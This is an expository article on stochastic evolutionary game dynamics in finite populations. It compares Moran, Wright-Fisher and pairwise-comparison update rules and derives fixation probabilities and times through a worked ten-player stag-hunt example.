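# Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in finite populations: Moran processes, fixation probabilities and stochastic stability

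## Why population size changes the prediction

Stochastic evolutionary dynamics is the mathematical study of how the make-up of a population changes when chance partly decides who reproduces. The population may consist of bacteria with different genes, people who imitate one another's habits, or artificial learning agents, as in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026). Each of the N individuals carries one of a few variants, and occasionally a copy of one individual's variant replaces another's. Selection is the tendency of variants that do better to leave more copies. Drift is the change in variant frequencies caused by chance in who reproduces or is copied. A variant reaches fixation when every individual carries it.

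Much of the older theory assumes a population so large that drift averages out and selection alone determines the outcome. In a finite population, however, a worse variant sometimes reaches fixation, and a better one can easily disappear while it still has only a few carriers.

The subject began in genetics, where R. A. Fisher published the first analysis of random changes in gene frequencies in 1922. According to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, that work led to Sewall Wright's extensive studies of the same problem. In Wright's model, a new generation replaces the old one all at once. Moran modified the model in 1958 so that births and deaths happen one at a time, and obtained an exact solution. At about the same time, Kimura presented new results on the chance that a mutant gene reaches fixation. By 2004, biologists and economists had already studied games in finite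 groups. That year, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues put the payoffs of a game into Moran's process in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, and derived conditions under which selection helps one strategy displace another.

### The prediction for an infinite population

Four numbers describe a game between two strategies, A and B:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
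| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

If a share x of the population plays A, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, an A player earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a B player earns cx + d(1 − x). Evolutionary game theory treats this average payoff as fitness, the rate at which a type leaves copies of itself. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supposed that the number of individuals of each type grows exponentially at a rate equal to its fitness. It follows that a type's share of the population grows in proportion to the gap between its own fitness and the population's average. For two strategies this gives the replicator equation:

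dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

Taylor and Jonker had in mind strategies spreading either through offspring who inherit them from a parent or through individuals who switch to strategies that are doing well. Either way, the starting shares determine all later shares, and the equation does not include the population size, N.

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort the possible outcomes into four cases.

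| Payoffs | What the replicator equation predicts |
|---|---|
| a > c and b > d | Dominance: A takes over from any mixture (B does, if both signs reverse) |
| a < c and b > d | Coexistence: the population settles at a stable mixture |
| a > c and b < d | Two stable states: all A or all B, depending on the start |
| a = c and b = d | Neutrality: every mixture stays as it is |

In the cases of coexistence and of two stable states, the strategies earn the same at one intermediate share of A:

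x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

Under coexistence, the population moves towards x*. When there are two stable states, it moves away from x*, which is therefore an invasion barrier. A spreads if its share starts above x* and dies out if it starts below.

The classical test of whether a resident strategy can hold its place is older than the equation. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. They looked for an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no mutant can exceed in fitness once most of the population has adopted it. In the notation above, B is evolutionarily stable against A if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. The second condition covers ties, where a mutant does exactly as well against residents as they do against each other. Such a mutant can multiply by drift until mutants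 often meet, and the payoffs from those meetings then matter. The 1973 argument therefore included drift, but only for ties. When d > b, the definition assumes that a rare mutant fails.

### A stag hunt among ten players

Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Let hunting stag be strategy A, with a payoff of 5 against another stag hunter and 0 against a hare hunter. Hunting hare has a payoff of 3 whatever the other player does. Then a = 5, b = 0, c = d = 3, and the invasion barrier is x* = 3/5 = 0.6.

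Both strategies are evolutionarily stable. Everyone would be better off if all hunted stag, but hare is risk-dominant, meaning it has the higher average payoff when the two strategies are equally common (3 against 2.5). Under the replicator equation, any population with fewer than 60 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting hare. A single stag hunter among nine hare hunters is only 10 per cent of the population, so the equation predicts that stag hunting will die out.

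In a population of ten, players cannot hunt with themselves, so when there are i stag hunters, each has i − 1 others among nine possible partners and an average payoff of 5(i − 1)/9. The equation gives the two strategies equal payoffs when six of the ten hunt stag, but with this correction stag hunters average 2.78 while hare hunters still get 3. Stag hunting has the higher payoff only when there are at least seven stag hunters, at which point it averages 3.33. The correction is small here, but in other games it can reverse the prediction.

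Chance makes the larger difference. Suppose that at each step one individual reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. The number of stag hunters then goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same. Payoffs affect the odds of each outcome but don't determine which one occurs. The effect of chance depends on the population size, N. If a whole new generation draws its strategies at random from a population in which half are stag hunters, the new share of stag hunters has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N), which is about 16 percentage points for ten individuals and 0.05 points for a million. This random drift has no average direction, but it tends to reduce the number of variants within a population and make separate populations more different from one another, as *Effective population size for culturally evolving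 traits* explains.

Once everyone hunts hare, there is no stag hunter left to copy, and the same is true of hare hunters once everyone hunts stag. Without mutation, these two uniform states are absorbing, which means the population can enter them but never leave. One type always takes over eventually, because from any mixture there is some chance, however slight, that the next few steps all go the same way and leave only one type. If that chance is at least p over a run of steps, the chance that the population is still mixed after k such runs is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

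That holds even for games in which the replicator equation predicts permanent coexistence. Traulsen and Hauert note that in those games the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size, so a large population may stay mixed for longer than anyone could observe it. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, asked which stable mixtures of the replicator equation correspond to long-lived mixtures of this kind. They tested whether the chance of eventual fixation has become nearly independent of the starting share, a sign that the population stayed in the mixture long enough for its initial composition to stop mattering. Some stable mixtures fail this test even when the population is large.

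### The neutral benchmark

Even a variant with no advantage can take over a finite population. If ten individuals have equal payoffs and different names, and offspring inherit their parent's name, then by the argument above the whole population will eventually share one name. The founders differ only in name, so each name has the same 1/10 chance of being the last one left. In general, a single neutral variant in a population of N reaches fixation with probability 1/N, and a neutral variant with i carriers does so with probability i/N.

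The same figure also follows from a slightly different assumption. If the number of carriers is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one in every mixed state, its expected value stays constant. The number starts at 1 and ends at either N or 0, so its expected final value, N times the fixation probability, must equal 1.

The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a single copy of a variant, introduced into a population of residents of another type, eventually replaces them all. In a population of size N, a neutral variant has ρ = 1/N, so selection favours replacement if ρ is above 1/N and opposes it if ρ is below. For the lone stag hunter, the neutral benchmark is 0.1, while the replicator equation implies a fixation probability of zero. An exact formula gives the actual value from the odds, at each number of stag hunters, that the number falls by one rather than rises by one.

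### When size reverses the direction of selection

Population size can change which strategy selection favors, so a finite population is not simply an infinite one with noise added. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example. Strategy A earns 3.1 against itself and 1.02 against B, while strategy B earns 3 against A and 1 against itself. A does better than B against either opponent, so under the replicator equation it takes over from any starting mix of the two. But in a population of one A player and one B player, the two can only meet each other, so A earns 1.02 and B earns 3.

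That handicap shrinks slowly as the population grows. Up to N = 21, B earns more in every mixture of the two strategies. From 22 to 101, each strategy earns more when it is common, so a game of dominance behaves like one with two stable states. Only from 102 upwards does A earn more in every mixture, as the infinite-population analysis predicts. The fixation probabilities change at different population sizes. Selection favours B replacing A up to N = 30, neither replacement from 31 to 50, and A replacing B from 51 on.

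For each of two strategies, Taylor and colleagues ask whether a lone mutant earns more than the residents and whether its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Eight of the sixteen possible combinations of answers can occur, whereas the infinite-population theory has three generic outcomes. The payoff matrix alone therefore does not even determine which strategy selection favours.

### What "infinite population" means

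No real population is infinite, and Abrams (2024) argues in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift* that even an imaginary infinite population could not evolve. Evolution is a change in relative frequencies. Half of an infinite set is still infinite, and infinity divided by infinity is undefined, so a variant in an infinite population cannot have a frequency of one half. The x in the replicator equation is a real number that represents a share but is not calculated from a count of individuals.

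Abrams concludes that "infinite population" is a figure of speech. Modellers use it to indicate that they have left out certain effects of drift, and the context shows which ones. Abrams finds that neither "very large" nor "the limit that a model approaches as N grows" fits every way biologists use the term. A textbook model by John Gillespie has no drift but specifies a population of 5,000, which is used only to determine when the simulation stops. A model in Brian and Deborah Charlesworth's textbook ignores chance for more than half of its derivation, then includes the probability that a new mutation dies out by chance.

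Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that no population is large enough for finite-size effects to be safely ignored in general. They studied a snowdrift game, in which each member of a group bears the cost of its own contribution to a benefit that all members share. For any population size N, there are costs and benefits for which a mutant very similar to the residents has a lower payoff than they do while it is rare, but still has a fixation probability above 1/N. The infinite-population model cannot represent this case, because a finite number of mutants among infinitely many residents cannot affect anyone's payoff.

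This is compatible with a result of Nowak and colleagues that seems to contradict it. They fix the payoffs and the strength of selection, with d > b so that the resident does strictly better against itself than the mutant does against it, and find that ρ falls to zero as N grows. Here we fix the population at any large size first, and then choose a game in which A earns an enormous amount against itself. A needs luck only to grow from one player to two, because two A players earn far more than everyone else. If fitness equals payoff and c = 0, then ρ approaches b/(b + d), which is one third when b = 1 and d = 2, however many residents there are.

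For two given strategies, the infinite-population prediction that a rare mutant fails becomes reliable as N grows, but there is no rule of thumb for how large N must be. The prediction is less reliable when strategies vary continuously, because a mutant can then differ from the residents by an arbitrarily small amount. Molina and Earn find that the outcome in this case can depend on the replacement rule at every population size, though they also identify snowdrift games for which the infinite-population prediction holds in all sufficiently large populations under any rule.

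### The choices an analyst has to make

To calculate the stag hunter's chances, an analyst has to answer five questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. By what rule does one type replace another? Individuals may be born and die one at a time, a whole generation may give way to the next, or one player may look at another's payoff and decide whether to copy it.
2. How large is the population? The headcount is often the wrong figure, because a few individuals may do most of the reproducing.
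3. How strongly do payoffs affect reproduction or copying? This is the selection intensity, β, which some papers write as w. At zero, the lone stag hunter's chance is 0.1 whatever the payoffs. If fitness is simply equal to payoff, a lone stag hunter, who earns nothing, never reproduces.
4. Do new variants keep appearing? With mutation in both directions neither uniform state is absorbing any longer, and the thing to calculate is the share of time that the population spends in each state.
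5. Who meets whom, and who can replace whom? In a well-mixed population of ten, two stag hunters spend eight ninths of their encounters with hare hunters. If they are neighbours and hunt mainly with each other, most of their hunts pay 5.

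## Choosing the rule by which one type replaces another

Payoffs alone don't determine which hunter replaces which, so the model also needs an update rule. Three rules are standard. We can compare them in a population of four stag hunters, who earn 1.67 on average, and six hare hunters, who earn 3.

### The Moran process

Each step of the Moran process consists of one birth and one death:

1. Convert every individual's payoff π into a fitness.
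2. Draw a parent, with chances proportional to fitness.
3. Draw one individual to die, with the same chance for everyone, including the parent.
4. Put a copy of the parent in the empty place.

Let i stag hunters have fitness f_A and N − i hare hunters have fitness f_B. The number of stag hunters rises only if a stag hunter reproduces and a hare hunter dies, and it falls only in the opposite case:

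T⁺ = [i f_A / (i f_A + (N − i) f_B)] × (N − i)/N

T⁻ = [(N − i) f_B / (i f_A + (N − i) f_B)] × i/N

There are two common ways to convert payoff π into fitness. The linear form, 1 − w + wπ, is a weighted average of a background fitness of 1 and the payoff, where the selection intensity w is between 0 and 1. It can't be used if a negative payoff makes fitness negative. The exponential form, exp(βπ), is positive for any payoff, so its selection intensity β has no upper limit.

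With w = 0.5, a stag hunter's fitness is 1.33 and a hare hunter's is 2. The parent is a stag hunter with probability 5.33/17.33 = 0.308, and a hare hunter dies with probability 0.6, so T⁺ = 0.185. The same calculation gives T⁻ = 0.277.

### The Wright–Fisher process

Here a step is a whole generation. Everyone produces a large number of offspring in proportion to fitness, and a random sample of N offspring becomes the next population. Each of the N places therefore goes to a stag hunter with probability p = i f_A / (i f_A + (N − i) f_B), and the chance of ending up with j stag hunters is the binomial probability

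T(i → j) = C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of N. With exponential fitness and β = 0.5, p is 0.255. The next generation has 2.55 stag hunters on average, but it can have any number from none to ten. Stag hunting dies out in this single step with probability 0.053, whereas the Moran process would need at least four steps. These jumps have a mathematical cost: as Traulsen and Hauert point out, the exact formula for fixation probabilities covers only processes that change the count by one at a time.

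### Pairwise comparison

In the third rule nobody has to die. One individual, the learner, looks at another, the model, and copies the model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βΔπ))

where Δπ is the model's payoff minus the learner's. Physicists call this the Fermi function. It equals one half when the payoffs are the same, and approaches 1 as the model's advantage grows. A learner sometimes copies a model who is doing worse. If both individuals are random draws from the whole population, the step probabilities are

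T± = [i(N − i)/N²] × 1/(1 + exp(∓β(π_A − π_B)))

With β = 0.5, a hare hunter who looks at a stag hunter switches with probability 0.339, and a stag hunter who looks at a hare hunter switches with probability 0.661. Each of these pairings is drawn with probability 0.24.

One step from four stag hunters out of ten, at a selection intensity of 0.5, gives these results:

| Rule | More stag hunters | Fewer | Same number | Average change |
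|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, linear fitness | 0.185 | 0.277 | 0.538 | −0.092 |
| Moran, exponential fitness | 0.153 | 0.298 | 0.549 | −0.145 |
| Wright–Fisher, exponential fitness | 0.084 | 0.764 | 0.152 | −1.450 |
| Pairwise comparison, Fermi function | 0.081 | 0.159 | 0.760 | −0.077 |

### Units of time

The average change under Wright–Fisher is exactly ten times the change under the Moran process with the same fitness, because ten individuals are replaced instead of one. But N Moran steps produce twice as much drift as one Wright–Fisher generation, although both involve N births. Two random members of a Wright–Fisher population have the same parent with probability 1/N. In the Moran process, according to *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026), the chance that two lines of descent meet in a given step is 2/N², which adds up to about 2/N over N steps. *Mutation-selection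 equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) derives the long-run shares of strategies under weak selection for both processes. The formulas differ only by this factor of two, with 2Nu in the Wright–Fisher result where the Moran result has Nu, and u is the mutation probability.

Pairwise comparison is slower than the Moran process because half of all comparisons end without copying when payoffs are equal. A neutral variant that does take over needs N(N − 1) steps on average under the Moran process and 2N(N − 1) under the Fermi rule, or 90 and 180 steps in a population of ten.

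### When the rules agree

For the Moran process and pairwise comparison, the fixation probability depends only on the ratio T⁻/T⁺ in each mixed state. The frequency of steps that leave the population unchanged affects the time to fixation but not the fixation probability. The ratio is f_B/f_A under the Moran process. Under pairwise comparison, it is the chance that an A player copies a B player divided by the chance that a B player copies an A player.

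When selection is weak, all these ratios are close to 1 and differ from 1 in proportion to the payoff gap. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, expanded the fixation probability in powers of β for a general version of each rule. To first order, their result can be written as

ρ ≈ 1/N + (sβ/N²) × Σ (N − i) D_i

where D_i is the payoff of A minus the payoff of B when there are i A players, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N − 1. Gaps at low values of i count most. The rule enters only through s, a constant that measures how steeply fitness or the copying probability responds to payoff near β = 0. A rule with twice the slope gives the same result as doubling β, so rescaling β removes the difference. For linear fitness, exponential fitness and the Fermi function, s is 1.

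For the lone stag hunter this gives ρ ≈ 0.1 − 0.683β. At a selection intensity of 0.01, the exact value is 0.0934 under the Fermi rule and under the Moran process with either linear or exponential fitness. At 0.5 the approximation fails, giving a negative probability. The exact value is then 0.0045 with linear fitness and 0.0017 with exponential fitness or the Fermi rule.

The rules first differ in the second-order term. All pairwise comparison rules still agree at this order after rescaling, but Moran processes do not, because their second-order term depends on the curvature of the fitness function and the payoffs themselves as well as on payoff differences. This extra part vanishes with exponential fitness.

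The Wright–Fisher process belongs to the same family when N times the selection intensity is far below 1. In that range, *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* finds the same condition on the invasion barrier for the Wright–Fisher process, the Moran process and a pairwise rule with a linear copying probability. Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, extend the first-order result, again up to one constant, to any fitness function that is linear in payoff to first order.

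Agreement near β = 0 does not guarantee agreement under stronger selection, particularly in larger games. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) prove in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that with more than two strategies, or more than two players per game, the qualitative conclusions from weak selection generally fail even at moderate selection strength.

### Payoff levels and payoff differences

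Suppose every hunter receives an extra 10 regardless of what they hunt. This changes nothing under the Fermi rule, because the 10 cancels in Δπ, or under exponential fitness, because it multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor. Under linear fitness with w = 0.5, however, it makes selection much weaker. When there are four stag hunters, each now has a fitness of 6.33 against 7 for a hare hunter, compared with 1.33 against 2 before. The fixation probability of a lone stag hunter rises from 0.0045 to 0.057.

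Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, ask when a Moran process and a pairwise rule give the same fixation probability for every game and every β. If copying depends only on the payoff difference, fitness must be exponential. If the copying probabilities in the two directions also sum to 1, the pairwise rule must be the Fermi function. In the table, T⁻/T⁺ is 1.95 for both the Fermi rule and the Moran process with exponential fitness, although the individual probabilities differ. Linear fitness also has a matching pairwise rule, but only among rules in which the learner responds to both payoffs separately, for example by copying with probability equal to the model's fitness divided by the sum of the two fitnesses.

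Outside this pair, fixation probabilities can differ greatly between rules. In a population of ten where mutants always earn 1 and residents always earn 0.5, a single mutant's fixation probability approaches 1 under the Fermi rule as β grows without limit. With fitness 1 + βπ, it approaches only 0.50, because the mutant's fitness can never exceed twice that of the residents.

Even the matching pair gives the same result only for which type takes over. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, shows that no Moran process and pairwise rule have the same average change per step, T⁺ − T⁻, in all games. According to *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, the Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation in large populations, while a pairwise rule leads to the standard one. Within one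 population the two equations differ only in speed, but when two populations interact, the whole pattern of behaviour can differ.

### Copying only those who do better

Under some imitation rules, the learner copies a model who earns more and never one who earns less. The time between changes in the population is still random, but their direction is not, so every fixation probability in a game without ties is either 0 or 1. In the stag hunt with a population of ten, stag hunters are certain to disappear if there are six of them initially, because at that number they earn less than hare hunters, and certain to take over if there are seven. The Fermi rule approaches this behaviour as β grows.

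The weak-selection results do not apply here, since they require that learners sometimes switch when payoffs are equal and that the copying probability changes smoothly around that point. They can also fail to apply to a smooth rule, such as the Fermi function with Δπ³ in place of Δπ, because small payoff differences then have almost no effect and the first-order term is zero.

### Looking at others or at one's own prospects

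In the Moran process, the newcomer must take its parent's type. That is reasonable for offspring, but a person can decline to copy. The Fermi rule lets the learner decide whether to copy, but the learner still judges a strategy by what it earns for someone else. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) call both rules extrinsic for this reason. Under an intrinsic rule, an individual compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching (introspection) or with a target level (aspiration).

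The choice between introspection and imitation can reverse a prediction. In one public goods game, four players can each put 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by five and shared equally. If three contribute, each of them ends up with 2.75 and the free-rider with 3.75. The free-rider would get 4 by contributing too. Introspection therefore favours contributing, but a contributor who copies the highest earner stops contributing.

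Foster and colleagues prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in each mixed state, and mutation favours neither action, then under extrinsic rules of this kind cooperators make up at most half of the population in the long run, which is also their share under pure drift. Under introspection and aspiration rules, their share can exceed half. The size of the multiplier has no effect under the Fermi rule, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and that share cancels in the payoff difference. Under the Moran process with linear fitness, a larger multiplier raises cooperation, though never above half.

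The stag hunt contains a small version of the same conflict. With six stag hunters, each earns 2.78 and a hare hunter earns 3, so a hare hunter who compares payoffs has no reason to copy them. But if it switched, it would be the seventh stag hunter and earn 3.33.

Genetic and cultural evolution diverge more when individuals differ, since a strategy that benefits the individual being imitated may not benefit the imitator. McAvoy (2015) finds that such asymmetric games reveal differences between the two processes that do not appear in symmetric games.

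### Criteria for choosing

The basic form of the rule should match the event that changes the population. The Moran process suits organisms that reproduce one at a time in overlapping generations, and Wright–Fisher suits those whose whole generation is replaced at once, such as annual plants. Pairwise comparison suits imitation. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) follows this division, using a Moran process for births and deaths and pairwise comparison for culture. For people, the choice also depends on whether they can see what others earn or can work out their own alternatives, which is partly an experimental question. On a network, the order of birth and death also matters.

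The fitness function depends on what the payoffs measure. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2013), in *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection*, distinguish the average number of offspring from the exponential growth rate, which is its logarithm. Payoffs that measure numbers of offspring can serve as fitness directly, but payoffs that measure growth rates must be exponentiated to give numbers of offspring. The distinction hardly matters when effects are small, but they were large in the bacterial experiment that Wu and colleagues re-examine. The fraction of cells that survived as spores rose almost exponentially with the share of cooperators, so its logarithm rose almost linearly.

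Exponential fitness is also safer when the zero point of the payoffs is arbitrary or when the payoffs are losses. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) uses it in a Moran process for people searching for a free seat in a library. The payoff is time lost, so a longer search has to give a lower but still positive fitness.

If the evidence does not show which rule applies, the calculation is worth repeating under a second rule. Comparing the exponential Moran process with the Fermi rule tests only the time scale, because their fixation probabilities are identical. Linear fitness is a more demanding check, as is an intrinsic rule in cases where people can judge their own prospects.

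## Calculating the probability and the time of takeover

For any update rule that changes the number of A players, i, by at most one per step, the probabilities that i increases, T⁺(i), and decreases, T⁻(i), determine the fixation probability exactly.

### The exact formula

Let φ(i) be the probability that A takes over from a start with i A players. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, and the fixation probability of a lone A player, ρ_A, is φ(1). Traulsen and Hauert begin the derivation by looking one step ahead:

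φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ(i) + T⁺(i) φ(i + 1)

The terms for staying at i cancel, which leaves

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], where γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)

Each additional A player therefore raises the chance of takeover by γ times as much as the one before. The first raises it from 0 to ρ_A, the second adds γ(1)ρ_A, the third adds γ(1)γ(2)ρ_A, and so on. In general, the (k + 1)th adds P(k)ρ_A, where P(k) is the product γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k) and P(0) = 1.

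Now add up all N increments. Every intermediate φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to φ(N) − φ(0) = 1. Hence

ρ_A = 1 / [1 + P(1) + P(2) + … + P(N − 1)]

Stopping after i increments gives the chance from any other start:

φ(i) = ρ_A [1 + P(1) + … + P(i − 1)]

If every γ equals 1, all the products are 1 and the formula returns the neutral benchmark, 1/N.

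The opposite event needs no second derivation. A lone B player takes over exactly when the other N − 1 players, all A, fail to do so. Its fixation probability ρ_B is therefore 1 − φ(N − 1), which is the last increment, P(N − 1)ρ_A. So

ρ_B/ρ_A = γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)

Under the Fermi rule, γ(i) = exp(−βD_i), where D_i is again A's payoff minus B's, and the ratio becomes exp(−βΣD_i). Adding up the payoff differences over all mixed states is therefore enough to determine which strategy replaces the other more easily. When mutations are rare, the ratio also determines how the population divides its time between the two uniform states.

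### The stag hunt, state by state

With ten players, D_i = 5(i − 1)/9 − 3. At β = 0.5 the Fermi rule gives these values:

| Stag hunters i | D_i | γ(i) | P(i) | φ(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | 4.482 | 4.48 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | −2.44 | 3.395 | 15.21 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | −1.89 | 2.571 | 39.12 | 0.036 |
| 4 | −1.33 | 1.948 | 76.20 | 0.103 |
| 5 | −0.78 | 1.475 | 112.42 | 0.234 |
| 6 | −0.22 | 1.118 | 125.63 | 0.427 |
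| 7 | 0.33 | 0.846 | 106.34 | 0.643 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.641 | 68.18 | 0.826 |
| 9 | 1.44 | 0.486 | 33.12 | 0.943 |

The nine products add up to 580.70, so a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 1/581.70, or about 0.0017. A lone hare hunter among nine stag hunters takes over with probability 0.057, which is 33.12 times as high. Both probabilities are below the neutral value of 0.1 because either newcomer starts out earning less than the residents.

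The products grow as long as hunting hare has the higher payoff and shrink once there are seven stag hunters. The largest terms in the sum come from the states around the invasion barrier, so their size largely determines how small ρ is. The probabilities in the last column rise gradually, and five stag hunters take over almost one time in four, whereas the replicator equation predicts certain failure below the barrier and certain success above it.

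### Constant fitness

If A players always have r times the fitness of B players, then γ = 1/r in every state of the Moran process. The products form a geometric series, and

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

With r = 1.1 and N = 100, ρ is about 0.091, nine times the neutral benchmark. Even so, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage dies out ten times out of eleven. A larger population would hardly change ρ, since 1.1^100 is about 13,800 and the denominator is almost 1. Nearly all the extinctions occur before the variant has spread beyond a few carriers.

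Games in which A always does better than B behave similarly. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring set fitness equal to payoff and find that ρ_A approaches 1 − d/b as N grows, where b is A's payoff against B and d is B's payoff against itself. The other two payoffs don't affect this limit because a rare mutant seldom meets its own kind. Under the Fermi rule, if the payoff gap has the same value v in every state, the fixation probability is exactly that of a variant with constant relative fitness r = exp(βv).

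### Kimura's formula and the factor of two

A Wright–Fisher population can jump from any mixed state to any other, so the one-step recursion fails. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated the share x of a gene as a continuous quantity with a mean change M(x) and a variance V(x) per generation. Starting from share p, the probability of fixation is

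u(p) = ∫₀^p G(x) dx / ∫₀^1 G(x) dx, where G(x) = exp(−∫₀^x 2M(z)/V(z) dz)

This has the same form as the exact result, with G in place of the products P and integrals in place of the sums. For a variant with a constant advantage s among N individuals that carry one gene copy each, M = sx(1 − x) and V = x(1 − x)/N. A single mutant then has

ρ ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura wrote the formula for a population of N diploid organisms, which carry 2N gene copies. The exponent in the denominator is then −4Ns, and the neutral value is 1/(2N). When s is small and Ns is large, both versions reduce to ρ ≈ 2s, which Haldane found in 1927.

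With s = 0.1 and N = 100, the formula gives 0.181, twice the result for the Moran process. The advantage is the same in both models, but the Moran process has twice the drift per generation. Czuppon and Traulsen (2021), in *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit*, attribute this to differences in how the two models sample individuals. Doubling V halves the exponents, so the Moran version contains s and Ns where the Wright–Fisher version contains 2s and 2Ns. More variation in the number of offspring makes a rare variant more likely to leave none. In an example from *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* with s = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the chance of fixation falls from 0.181 to 0.039 if the variance in offspring number is five times its mean.

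Kimura's formula is an approximation for large populations and small advantages, whereas the product formula is exact for the Moran process. The approximation error is modest at s = 0.1, where the exact Wright–Fisher value for N = 100 is 0.1758. This value has no closed-form expression, but a computer can find it by solving the one-step equations for all states together.

The continuous approach also covers cases in which the advantage fluctuates from one generation to the next. Kimura considered a very large population in which the average advantage is a tenth of the variance of the fluctuations. In this case, a gene that starts with a 1 per cent share takes over only about 3 per cent of the time, although any constant advantage would make its success almost certain.

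### How long takeover takes

Two averages answer different questions. The unconditional fixation time is the mean number of steps until either type has taken over. The conditional fixation time counts only the runs in which the newcomer wins. Looking one step ahead works here too, with one step added to the count each time:

t(i) = 1 + T⁻(i) t(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] t(i) + T⁺(i) t(i + 1)

For a lone A player, Traulsen and Hauert's solutions are, in the notation above,

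unconditional: t = ρ_A Σ_k Σ_l P(k) / [P(l) T⁺(l)]

conditional: t_A = Σ_k Σ_l φ(l) P(k) / [P(l) T⁺(l)]

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and l from 1 to k.

In a population of ten, a neutral variant that takes over needs 90 Moran steps on average. The unconditional average, which also includes variants that are lost, is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or about 28 steps, because most new variants soon disappear. Individual runs vary widely. Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant*, derived the distribution of fixation times for neutral genes and found a standard deviation of more than half the mean, with a long tail of slow cases.

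In the stag hunt under the Fermi rule, a population with one stag hunter becomes uniform after 16 steps on average, almost always because the stag hunter dies out. In the rare runs where stag hunters take over, they need 99 steps on average, compared with 180 for a neutral variant. Selection acts against stag hunters while they are few, so they usually die out if they stay rare for long, and the runs in which they take over are mostly those in which they quickly became common enough for selection to favor them. The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same fixation probability ρ, but its successful runs take 59 steps on average.

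A lone hare hunter is 33 times as likely to take over the population as a lone stag hunter, but a successful takeover takes equally long for both. Antal and Scheuring prove that these two conditional times are equal in every game. Reversing any path from one A player to N gives a path of the same length from N − 1 A players to none. The probabilities of the two paths differ by the factor γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1), which is the same for every path. This factor therefore changes the probability of takeover, in agreement with the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A, but does not affect the distribution of times.

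For large N, and with fitness equal to payoff in the Moran process, Antal and Scheuring obtain the following behaviour:

| Game | Fixation probability of a lone mutant | Conditional time grows like |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates B | 1 − d/b for A, exponentially small for B | N ln N |
| Two stable states | exponentially small for both | N ln N |
| Neutral | 1/N | N² |
| Coexistence | stays above a positive limit for at least one type | an exponential of N |

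### A probability that never matters in practice

The last row of the table is easy to misread. Suppose two strategies each earn 2 against the other and nothing against themselves, so the rarer one always does better. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.5, a lone mutant has a fixation probability of 0.27 in a population of ten and 0.31 in a population of a hundred. These numbers alone make takeover look common.

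In the population of ten, a successful takeover takes about 440 steps on average. In the population of a hundred, it takes about 6.5 trillion, compared with 19,800 for a neutral variant. At a million steps per second, a takeover of average length would take 75 days to simulate. Within any realistic period, an observer would see the two types in roughly equal numbers.

In a population of 100, the probability that A eventually takes over is 0.50 from any start between 20 and 80 A players. Chalub and Souza use this kind of plateau to identify long-lived mixtures. Stronger selection makes the mixture last even longer. According to *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009), fixation never occurs in coexistence games in the limit of infinite β, so a fixation probability has no meaning there. The time to fixation is therefore worth calculating along with the probability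 whenever each strategy does better when rare.

### More than two types

With two types, the population moves along a line and must pass through every state in between to get from one end to the other. With three, it moves within a triangle and can go around any given state, so the product formula no longer applies. The one-step equations still hold, but they have one unknown for every mixture that contains all three types, or 4,851 when N = 100.

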